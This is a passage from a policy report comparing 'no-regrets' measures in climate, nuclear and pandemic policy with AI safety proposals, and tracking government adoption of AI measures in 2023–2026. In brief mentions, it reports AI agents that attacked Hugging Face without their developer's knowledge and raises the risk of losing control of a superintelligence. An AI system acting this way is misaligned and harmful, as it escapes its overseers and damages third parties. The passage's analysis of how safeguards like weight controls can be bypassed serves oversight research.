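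The AI Futures Project has gone further. According to Timewell's summary, *AI 2040* also outlines Plans B, C, D and S, which range from sabotaging Chinese projects to an indefinite halt. But these are alternatives for governments choosing a plan today. If Plan A collapsed in the mid-2030s, the world would have far more chips, training methods would be public, and AI systems would be as capable as the most gifted people. Kokotajlo would like to destroy the data centres built after the deal, but that would address only the chips, and each government would have to trust the other to destroy its own.

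Both plans recognize the danger, so by the three questions this is not a blind spot. It is still the most serious of the seven weaknesses, because without a good answer both plans would do worse even if all their assumptions were right. *AI as Normal Technology* is less exposed, because resilience doesn't depend on an agreement that could collapse. Its approach would still need to change if AI turned out not to be normal, and the paper says governments should prepare for that.

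Scher and colleagues cite a 2025 statement that would prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and "strong public buy-in", but their suggested conditions for lifting the halt include the consensus and not the public support. A poll of 1,004 likely voters, published with the declaration, found that 69 per cent favoured prohibiting superintelligence until it is proven safe. This suggests many Americans might accept the aim of a halt, but the reported question didn't mention decades of restrictions or inspectors in data centres.

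Consent matters even more for the last stage of Plan A. Around 2040, once people are very certain that AI is aligned, governments would give it the final say over nuclear weapons while human leaders kept control of everyday policy. Future voters might be unable to reverse that decision. Plan A could require a referendum or a vote in the legislature first, though China has no comparable way for its citizens to refuse.

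## Measures called "no-regrets" in climate, nuclear and pandemic policy

In climate, nuclear and pandemic policy, governments have tried measures that opposing camps could support. Some of these measures have decades of results, which no AI measure has.

### "No regrets" in the climate talks

In January 1989, the American secretary of state, James Baker, told delegates to the new Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) that the world probably should not wait until scientists resolved every uncertainty. The Los Angeles Times' *40-Nation Environmental Panel* reported that he wanted countries to start with steps they could justify on their own merits. Energy efficiency was the usual example, because it would save money and reduce oil imports even if the climate did not warm. The IPCC's chairman, Bert Bolin, warned that efficiency would not be enough. Fossil fuels supplied 80 to 85 per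 cent of the world's energy, and their use was still growing.

In 2001 the IPCC defined a "no-regrets" option as a way of cutting emissions that brings enough other benefits to cover its cost. The term is stricter than "low-regret", which allows a small net cost.

By 1992, when 154 countries signed the United Nations climate convention, the American government was treating Baker's first steps as nearly its whole policy. *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*, a 1995 history by Hecht and Tirpak, two Environmental Protection Agency officials, lists "no regrets" as one of three American principles in the talks. The others were to cover all greenhouse gases and to keep action voluntary. European governments wanted binding targets with dates but reluctantly gave way.

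### The Michigan weatherization trial

Home insulation is a typical no-regrets measure. Since 1976 the American Weatherization Assistance Program has improved the homes of more than 7 million low-income families at no charge. An auditor models each house on a computer, and the programme pays only for energy measures predicted to save at least a dollar for every dollar spent. The US Department of Energy's *Program Evaluations* put the savings at $1.83 for every dollar the department invested.

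Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018), in *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, tested the programme in Michigan. They could not turn eligible families away, so they randomized encouragement instead. From 34,161 households they picked about a quarter at random and urged them to apply, with nearly 7,000 home visits, more than 32,000 phone calls and help with the paperwork. About 6 per cent of these households had their homes weatherized, compared with about 1 per cent of the rest. Since the groups were otherwise alike, the researchers could attribute any difference in energy use to the extra weatherized homes:

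effect per home = difference in average energy use ÷ difference in the share of homes weatherized.

The study found that weatherization cut a home's energy use by about 20 per cent. Because participation differed by 5 percentage points between the groups, their average energy use differed by only 1 per cent, so the trial needed a very large sample.

| Per household | Projected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
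| Energy saved per year, in million British thermal units | 56 | 17 |
| Value of energy saved per year | $653 | about $232 |
| Value over the life of the improvements | $9,810 | $2,349 |

The work cost $4,585 per household, about twice what it saved. Even at the 3 per cent discount rate used in the projection, the savings would be worth only about $2,900. Families did not cancel out the savings by heating their homes more. Fowlie and colleagues think the most likely cause of the gap between projected and actual savings is the model, which had also overestimated the homes' gas use before the work by more than 25 per cent.

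The IPCC's *Global, Regional, and National Costs and Ancillary Benefits* said the key question was whether policy could remove the obstacles to no-regrets measures cost-effectively. In Michigan, paperwork and a lack of interest were expensive obstacles even when home improvements were free. Encouraging households to accept them cost over $1,000 for each home weatherized, not counting the work itself.

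Supporters of the programme objected strongly when a first version of the study came out. ACEEE, a group that promotes energy efficiency, replied in *Residential energy efficiency works* (2015) that the study covered only one state during the economic stimulus of 2009–2012, when inexperienced crews were under pressure to spend money quickly. It also argued that nobody expects a programme for poor families to pay for itself through energy savings alone, because crews also fix gas leaks and install smoke detectors. It quoted Fowlie herself as unwilling to generalize from Michigan.

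The US Department of Energy's *Getting It Right* (2015) cited national evaluations in which energy savings were worth 1.4 times their cost in normal years and slightly less than their cost during the stimulus. It put the ratio at 4 with health and safety included, but the costs and benefits in its footnote give about 3. It also argued that the Michigan costs included safety repairs and that energy prices would probably rise. If both points are accepted, the cost falls to $3,894 and the savings rise to about $3,240, so the work still costs more than it saves in energy.

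The health benefits are harder to judge. Fowlie and colleagues object that the official evaluation credits a typical home with nearly $5,000 in benefits from avoided deaths, based on a survey question about whether anyone had needed medical attention because the home was too cold or too hot. *Two weeks on, a "WAP-up" on that E2e weatherization study*, from the environmental group NRDC, defends the computer model by arguing that auditors use it to rank improvements, not to measure savings. But the programme also uses the model's projections to decide which improvements to fund, so inflated projections lead it to pay for some that aren't worth the money.

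The programme may well be worthwhile in normal years, but other evidence supports the finding that projections are too high. Christensen, Francisco and colleagues studied more than 9,800 homes in Illinois for *Decomposing the Wedge Between Projected and Realized Returns in Energy Efficiency Programs* (2021) and found that the average home achieved 51 per cent of its projected savings. They attribute up to 41 per cent of the shortfall to errors in the model and up to 43 per cent to uneven workmanship. The UK government reported in 2025 that improvements had reduced heat loss by only about a third as much as a standard model predicted.

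The same research found, however, that improvements to about 42 per cent of the Illinois homes saved more than they cost. In *Energy Efficiency Can Deliver for Climate Policy* (2024), Christensen and colleagues predicted savings from past results instead of the engineering model. Choosing improvements based on these predictions would raise the benefit of each dollar spent from $0.93 to $1.23.

Several AI measures count as low-regret because of similar projections, such as Plan A's estimate of the cost of monitoring data centres, which nobody has checked against a working system. The Michigan improvements were projected to return more than twice their cost but returned about half their cost, so there is some reason to doubt a measure that is projected to only just cover its cost. The comparison is less useful for benefits, because a family can see its savings on a gas bill, while the main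 benefit of an AI safeguard may be preventing a disaster, which is harder to measure.

### The Washington–Moscow hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, in what Miller (2020) calls their first bilateral arms control agreement. The link, a teletype line, opened on 30 August. Hawks and doves could both support it because it made accidental war less likely without limiting any weapon.

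According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, Washington and Moscow used their hotline almost two dozen times during the Six-Day War of 1967, and President Nixon used it in 1971 and 1973. The most important exchange came after Israel fired on an American surveillance ship, the USS Liberty, and killed 34 people. eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool* reports that President Johnson assured the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the American forces rushing to the scene did not threaten Soviet ones. Simon and Simon (2017) argue in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* that Moscow used the line much more broadly than the two governments had intended in 1963.

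The historian Bernd Greiner disagrees, saying in DW's *Ukraine war* that the two sides tested the hotline but never used it for an urgent decision. The exchanges of 1967, some now declassified, are evidence against this. A weaker criticism, that the hotline did not stop the Soviet Union from invading Afghanistan in 1979, is easier to defend. AP reported that leaders did use it to discuss the invasion. A hotline can correct a misunderstanding, but it can't help much when the two sides understand each other and still disagree.

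A hotline for AI emergencies would have the same limits, and the people using it might also not know what their own AI systems were doing. Johnson knew where his ships were going, but OpenAI did not know at first that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. Doves wanted these locks to prevent an unauthorized launch, and hawks could accept them because they made it safer to keep American weapons at allied bases. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them.

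Missiles on American soil took longer to get locks. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on locks for Minuteman, the main land-based missile, until officials had studied a feasibility report. The missiles eventually got an unlocking panel, but Blair (2015), a former launch officer, writes that its code was eight zeros until 1977 and that every crew knew it.

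The Air Force told Congress that crews had never used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair replies with a 1973 manual that gives eight zeros as the panel's normal setting and a launch checklist with no step for entering any other code. He also quotes an official history from 1977, according to which the Air Force's Strategic Air Command needed to remove the code from the launch centres. That passage matters more than the digits because the lock could not have stopped crews from launching without orders if they already had the code.

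The command made the change mostly for practical reasons. It wanted to save money by using fewer crews and to let one of the two officers on duty sleep, so it needed something to replace the rule that two people always watch each other. From then on, the code came with the launch order. No crew launched a missile without authority before or after 1977, so we can't tell from the record how much the locks helped.

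AI companies could make the same mistake with controls on model weights, because strict controls slow down researchers, as locks might have slowed down a launch. A company could buy the right equipment and leave its staff an easy way around it. An inspector would miss this by only checking that the equipment was there, but might find it by trying to copy the weights. Unlike a lock on a nuclear weapon, which stays on the weapon if it is stolen, these controls don't protect the weights once a thief has copied them.

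### Accounting for fissile material

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Supporters of a large American arsenal and supporters of disarmament both wanted to keep these materials from other countries, and most countries accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check each plant's books with a simple sum:

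material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The result is almost never zero, because nobody can measure plutonium in pipes and tanks perfectly. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals.

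In 1992, inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples, but North Korea later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. In Iraq, inspectors visited the declared sites during the 1980s but missed a secret weapons programme that the government ran elsewhere. After the programme came to light following the 1991 Gulf War, governments negotiated an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

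A chip registry would be easier to keep accurate than an inventory of nuclear material, because chips have serial numbers and can be counted individually, while a small share of nuclear material can be left in a plant's pipes. The problem seen in Iraq would remain, since a complete record of declared chips would not reveal an undeclared factory. Chip accounting also becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient, because the same model can be trained with fewer chips, whereas physics sets the amount of plutonium a bomb needs.

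### Pandemic plans and the mask stockpile

American politicians of both parties supported pandemic plans and medical stockpiles. In 2019, the Global Health Security Index from Johns Hopkins University and the Nuclear Threat Initiative ranked the United States first of 195 countries for preparedness, but more than a million Americans later died of COVID-19.

Researchers disagree about whether the index predicted how well countries would do. Some compared its scores with reported deaths and found that countries with higher scores did no better, or even worse. But countries with good laboratories detect more of their deaths, and rich countries have more old people, who were much more likely to die. Studies that adjusted for age and unreported deaths found that countries with higher scores had fewer deaths. So the index probably measured something useful, but it could not measure whether leaders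 would use the plans and laboratories they had.

The mask stockpile was a simpler failure. The government handed out much of it during the 2009 influenza pandemic and did not rebuild it, and hospitals ran short in early 2020. Masks also expire, so if they last five years, the government has to replace a fifth of them every year even when nobody needs any. Politicians who get credit for creating a stockpile can later stop paying for it with hardly anyone noticing.

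The hotline shows that governments can maintain such a measure for decades. By its fiftieth anniversary in 2013, AP reported, Washington and Moscow had added telephone and email to the original telegraph link and were about to add video. The line is cheap, and regular test messages reveal faults before a crisis, whereas stockpiled masks can deteriorate unnoticed unless someone inspects them.

Government testing of AI needs even more upkeep than masks, because tests soon become too easy for new models. A testing centre that lost its funding for two years would still exist, but its tests might no longer reveal anything. An international ranking of countries' readiness for AI could mislead in the same way as the health index, because good monitoring doesn't help if staff let a test continue after an alert, as OpenAI's staff did.

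The pandemic comparison is weaker in one respect, because a human attacker or a capable AI system might study a country's defences to find the ones that have decayed, which a virus doesn't do.

### When easy measures replace hard ones

A measure that everyone supports can also give a government an excuse to stop there. In February 1990, President Bush spoke about global warming to an international meeting. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Cautions Against Global Warming Steps That Burden Industry* reported that critics had wanted specific goals for cutting carbon dioxide, and that his chief of staff had changed the text, reportedly to tone down its concern about warming. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Ties Action on Environment to Economics* added that the administration still wanted clearer scientific evidence. Two years later, the administration entered the final talks with "no regrets" as a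 principle and no binding targets.

It is hard to prove that the easy measures caused the delay. Hecht and Tirpak attribute the American refusal largely to the projected cost of cutting emissions, so the administration would probably have refused anyway. But it could offer "no regrets" measures as a respectable alternative. In 1995 the IPCC found that most countries had significant no-regrets options and also had good reasons to go beyond them. Governments that did set targets had trouble too, and Hecht and Tirpak note that Canada expected to miss its target for 2000.

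The same American administration acted firmly on acid rain, according to E&E News' *This is when the GOP turned away from climate policy*, so a general dislike of environmental rules was not the problem. The protection of the ozone layer is an even better counterexample. The Vienna Convention of 1985 obliged countries only to take "appropriate actions", but the United States attached a resolution directing the United Nations to start negotiating a binding protocol. Two years later, governments agreed in Montreal on a timetable for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals. The Vienna Convention, which was easy to agree on, led to this harder agreement partly because its negotiators had already arranged the next round of talks.

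Supporters of an AI halt have reason to fear the climate outcome, because a government could fund tests and publish safety reports for years and cite them whenever someone asked for a limit on training. Judging by the ozone talks, if these supporters back government capacity in the meantime, as Winter and Bullock advise, they should ask for something in return, such as a date for negotiations on limits or a test result that would trigger them.

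Delay may also do more harm with AI. A country that starts cutting emissions ten years late can still prevent some warming, but a limit on training would come too late if people had already lost control of a superintelligence. But some of the easy AI measures are necessary steps towards the hard ones. Governments could not enforce a cap on training without first knowing where the chips are, whereas insulating houses did little to make binding climate targets possible.

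## Which shared measures governments adopted, 2023–2026

If agreement among the plans predicts policy, governments should have adopted the shared measures more readily than those the plans disputed or ignored. The table covers the six shared measures up to early December 2026, a month after the Democrats won both houses of Congress.

*Proposed* includes bills, draft rules and non-binding guidance. *Adopted* means that a law, order or institution exists, and *funded* means that it has its own money. *Enforced* means that officials have used it, and *withdrawn* means that a government cancelled it. A dash means that the evidence contains no clear example.

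| Measure | US federal | US states | UK | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation capacity | Adopted 2023, funded; voluntary early access ordered June 2026 | – | Adopted 2023, funded | Adopted 2024, powers since August 2026 | Proposed in guidance |
| Compute tracking | Enforced in one survey, January 2024; withdrawn 2025; new bill pending | – | – | Adopted in part: notice of large training runs | – |
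| Weight security | Adopted January 2025, withdrawn May 2025 | Adopted in part, 2025: reports of theft | – | Adopted 2024 | Proposed in guidance |
| Alignment research | Proposed July 2025 | – | Funded 2025 | – | – |
| Emergency preparedness | Adopted in part, June 2026; shutdown powers proposed July 2026 | Adopted 2025: incident reports | – | Adopted 2024: incident reports | Proposed in guidance |
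| Transparency, whistleblowers | Proposed July 2026; voluntary pledge September 2026 | Adopted 2025 | – | Adopted 2024 | – |

### The 2023 order and its repeal

President Biden obtained voluntary safety pledges from AI companies in July 2023 and issued an executive order in October. The order led to the creation of the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI. It also required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing the most powerful models and from owners of the largest computing clusters.

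The department ran a mandatory survey in January 2024. In September it proposed making the reports quarterly, in a draft rule published in the Federal Register (2024). Developers would have reported their training plans, their safety test results and how they protected their weights. Cluster owners would have reported the location and computing power of each cluster. The rule would have advanced four of the six shared measures: evaluation, compute tracking, weight security and transparency towards government.

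The US Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule would have applied to few companies. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), it would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that size needs about 100,000 H100 chips at their rated speed, more than 6,000 times the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The department never finalised the rule, and President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office in January 2025.

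The Commerce Department withdrew a second set of rules, the AI Diffusion Rule, a few months later. The Biden administration had issued the rule in January 2025. It limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy and controlled exports of the weights of some powerful closed models. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that providers could exceed the chip limits if they met strict security standards and reported regularly. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that the department announced the withdrawal on 13 May, two days before some of the rule's requirements would have taken effect.

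The department's Bureau of Industry and Security instead issued guidance, including advice on preventing chip diversion, and worked on a replacement. Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes a draft that the department submitted for review in February 2026 under the title "AI Action Plan Implementation" and that later disappeared from the government's tracking system.

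The testing institute continued under a new name after the change of president. Its British counterpart also changed its name in 2025, from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. Both relied on voluntary cooperation, so a government that disliked regulation could keep them more easily than it could keep mandatory reports.

### Voluntary access and informal licences

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised tests of AI models for national security risks, preparation for AI incidents and research on controlling AI. The largest later step on testing was an executive order in June 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours before, reportedly after his former AI adviser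 David Sacks raised concerns.

Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, which may happen before a public release. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

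The same order includes some general resilience measures. It sets up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, and it directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain better defensive tools. Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended much the same measures.

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch by 8 July. The Center for American Progress, a progressive critic of the administration, gives this chronology in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) and argues that the programme is voluntary in name only. The right-leaning Foundation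 for American Innovation also reached that conclusion in June, in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

In August, officials finished the detailed framework for voluntary testing but did not publish it. It was still secret in October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered. Outsiders therefore can't check whether test results or political considerations decide which models companies may release.

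The White House returned to pledges in September, when Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers: internal controls, a company team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the auditors' reports. No agency supervises the accord, and a company that breaks it faces no penalty.

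The accord closely resembles the 2023 pledges. According to *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026), it adds a promise from companies to embed outside experts who could blow the whistle, which is close to the first step in Amodei's plan. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledges, told Sanger that the Biden administration had known pledges alone would not be enough.

A few days before the accord, the United States and China had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. Such a channel could serve every family of plan, much as the Moscow hotline suited both hawks and doves. But it commits neither country to inspections or limits, and the two governments use different names for the dialogue.

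### Binding rules in the states, Europe and China

California and New York went further than the federal government. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and protects whistleblowers. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, including theft of model weights and loss of control, as GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) notes. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers about 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois lawmakers addressed similar questions in SB 315, which is not in the table.

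SB 53 soon showed how much depends on definitions, since state officials judged that the Hugging Face attack fell below its reporting threshold.

A similar bill failed in Utah. HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue. These measures were close to what several plans recommend. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill, written by a Republican, passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate despite the broad agreement on its measures.

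The European Union has the most complete set of binding rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, protect them against theft, report serious incidents and notify the European Commission of very large training runs. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a model off the market and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The EU learns about large models through these rules but keeps no record of who owns AI chips.

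Individual European countries are creating their own AI testing bodies. Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an AI Security Institute. LawAI (2026) connects this decision to a promise Germany made at the Seoul summit in 2024.

China's position is harder to classify. A GCSP article reports that a framework from the standards body TC260 has a separate tier for the most advanced systems and that Chinese frameworks call for prompt reports of serious incidents. But the article's clearest example of testing for extreme risks before release comes from the Shanghai AI Lab, a research laboratory, not a regulator. The article also promotes a proposed global compact, so its author has some reason to emphasise agreement.

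Governments seem to be converging on which models to regulate. South Korea, the Chinese framework, the unfinished American rule, the Utah bill and the main bill in Congress all use a threshold of about 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the cap in MIRI's treaty. None of them forbids training above that threshold.

### The FRONTIER and Chip Security bills

The FRONTIER Act would turn several voluntary promises into federal law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July with cosponsors from both parties. Its main requirements are model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) adds that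 the commerce secretary could order a company to suspend work on a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk".

The bill originally stopped states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports. After the elections, Lori Trahan, its leading Democratic sponsor, proposed allowing stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that her version would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte. The Institute for Progress wants similar information about automated AI R&D.

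The Chip Security Act is much closer to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which was the last approval it needed from congressional leaders. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for the last half century, but this one had not passed when Eastland wrote.

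The Chip Security Act would require a way to detect whether exported chips have gone to a forbidden country. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March version that gives the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose the method, such as location checks or "periodic" audits. Rehman, who has no legal training, reasonably objects that chip owners could prepare for audits they expect.

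The act also covers only chips outside the United States. It would help catch smugglers, as *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes, but a halt or Plan A would need a record of American chips too. If passed, the act would therefore provide most of the compute tracking that race plans call for, but only part of what halt and slowdown plans call for.

### Measures the plans did not share

A fair test also has to ask how often governments adopt measures that the plans dispute or ignore. Six recent examples are:

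- **Chip sales to China.** Several plans want tight controls, but the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments.
- **Faster data-centre building.** The White House and the Institute for Progress want it, and supporters of a halt do not. Trump ordered faster federal permits in July 2025. Local opinion has moved the other way, and Crowell & Moring count more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres that voters passed in November 2026.
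- **Government control over model releases.** Halt plans and some slowdown plans would license or cap powerful models, while Narayanan and Kapoor object to licences. The controls on Anthropic's models and the delay to GPT-5.6 brought in a version of this without a law.
- **Rules on human-like chatbots.** The plans pay little attention to them. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) lists laws on conversational AI in Connecticut, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington, and Chinese rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026.
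- **A ban on superintelligence.** Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in September 2026. It has not become law.
- **A federal ban on state AI laws.** The Senate rejected a ten-year version by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. In December Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, but an order of that kind can't cancel them.

The next table compares these with the shared measures. "US" marks a measure that the federal government had at least partly in place in early December 2026.

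| | Adopted by at least one government | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by the plans | Evaluation capacity (US), emergency preparedness (US), weight security, alignment research, transparency | Compute tracking |
| Disputed or ignored | Chip sales to China (US), faster data-centre building (US), control over model releases (US), rules on chatbots | Ban on superintelligence, federal ban on state AI laws |

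Five of the six shared measures were adopted by at least one government, as were four of the six others. The American federal government adopted two of the shared measures and three of the others, or two if the halted chip sales no longer count. Agreement among the plans therefore did not noticeably predict adoption. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan similarly wrote that even measures both camps support, such as transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, had produced no concrete federal action.

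Twelve cases are too few to rule out a modest effect. With six measures in each group, even a gap of five adoptions against one would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time. The choice of comparison measures also affects the result, and adopted policies come to mind more easily than ideas nobody took up. Removing the two failed bans, for example, would make the measures outside the plans look more successful than the shared ones.

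Britain and the United States founded their testing institutes in 2023, before any of the eight plans appeared, so planners may have recommended evaluation capacity partly because it already existed. In that case, existing policy helped produce the agreement among the plans. The White House also wrote one of the plans and then carried out parts of it, so its actions are not independent evidence that the plan was persuasive.

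### Why some measures passed

Low cost does not explain much about which measures governments adopted. The abandoned reporting rule would have cost companies almost nothing, as Winter and Bullock pointed out, and CAISI remains short of money although it needs little. Data centres cost far more and had the president's support from the start.

Industry support better explains which measures governments adopted. The federal measures that companies accepted were mostly voluntary, including the testing agreements and the accord. Nvidia fought restrictions on its sales. In 2025 it led a campaign, backed by the White House, that removed the Gain AI Act from the defence bill. The act would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored it, told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against it.

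An industry group that includes Nvidia called the chip tracking in the Chip Security Act "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it. Nvidia did not confirm his account, but on 30 November it announced that some overseas customers would have to use software that can locate its chips. If Foster is right, the industry's technical objection delayed a measure that the companies already knew how to carry out.

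Companies do not always get the policies they want, though. OpenAI complied with the limits on GPT-5.6 but said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration opposed regulation, but it imposed these limits, one of the strictest measures in this comparison, within two weeks of promising not to require licences.

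Incidents seem to affect when governments adopt these measures. The June order came less than two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The Hugging Face attack led to bills, investigations and the accord, but to no new federal law by early December. The Chip Security Act had been pending since May 2025. On 29 October 2026, the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, to be a Chinese asset with a close relationship to Huang. Beijing denies the allegation. Within five weeks of the report, congressional leaders had cleared the act and two other bills on chip exports.

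The scandal was probably not the only cause. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the Senate's version of the defence bill already contained all three bills and that negotiations had been going on for months. The scandal revealed nothing new about whether location checks work, but it made opposing them more awkward. Lawmakers could act quickly because the bills were already written. Draft legislation may be the most useful result a widely supported proposal can produce before a crisis.

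Elections have so far ended more shared measures than they have created. The administration that took office in 2025 removed the reporting duties, the chip limits and the controls on weights within four months, but it could not repeal the laws in California and the EU. In one exit poll in November 2026, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The new majorities take office in January 2027, so their effect on the shared measures is still unknown. Because the scandal broke five days before the vote, it is impossible to tell from this case how much the scandal and the election each contributed to the progress of the chip bills.
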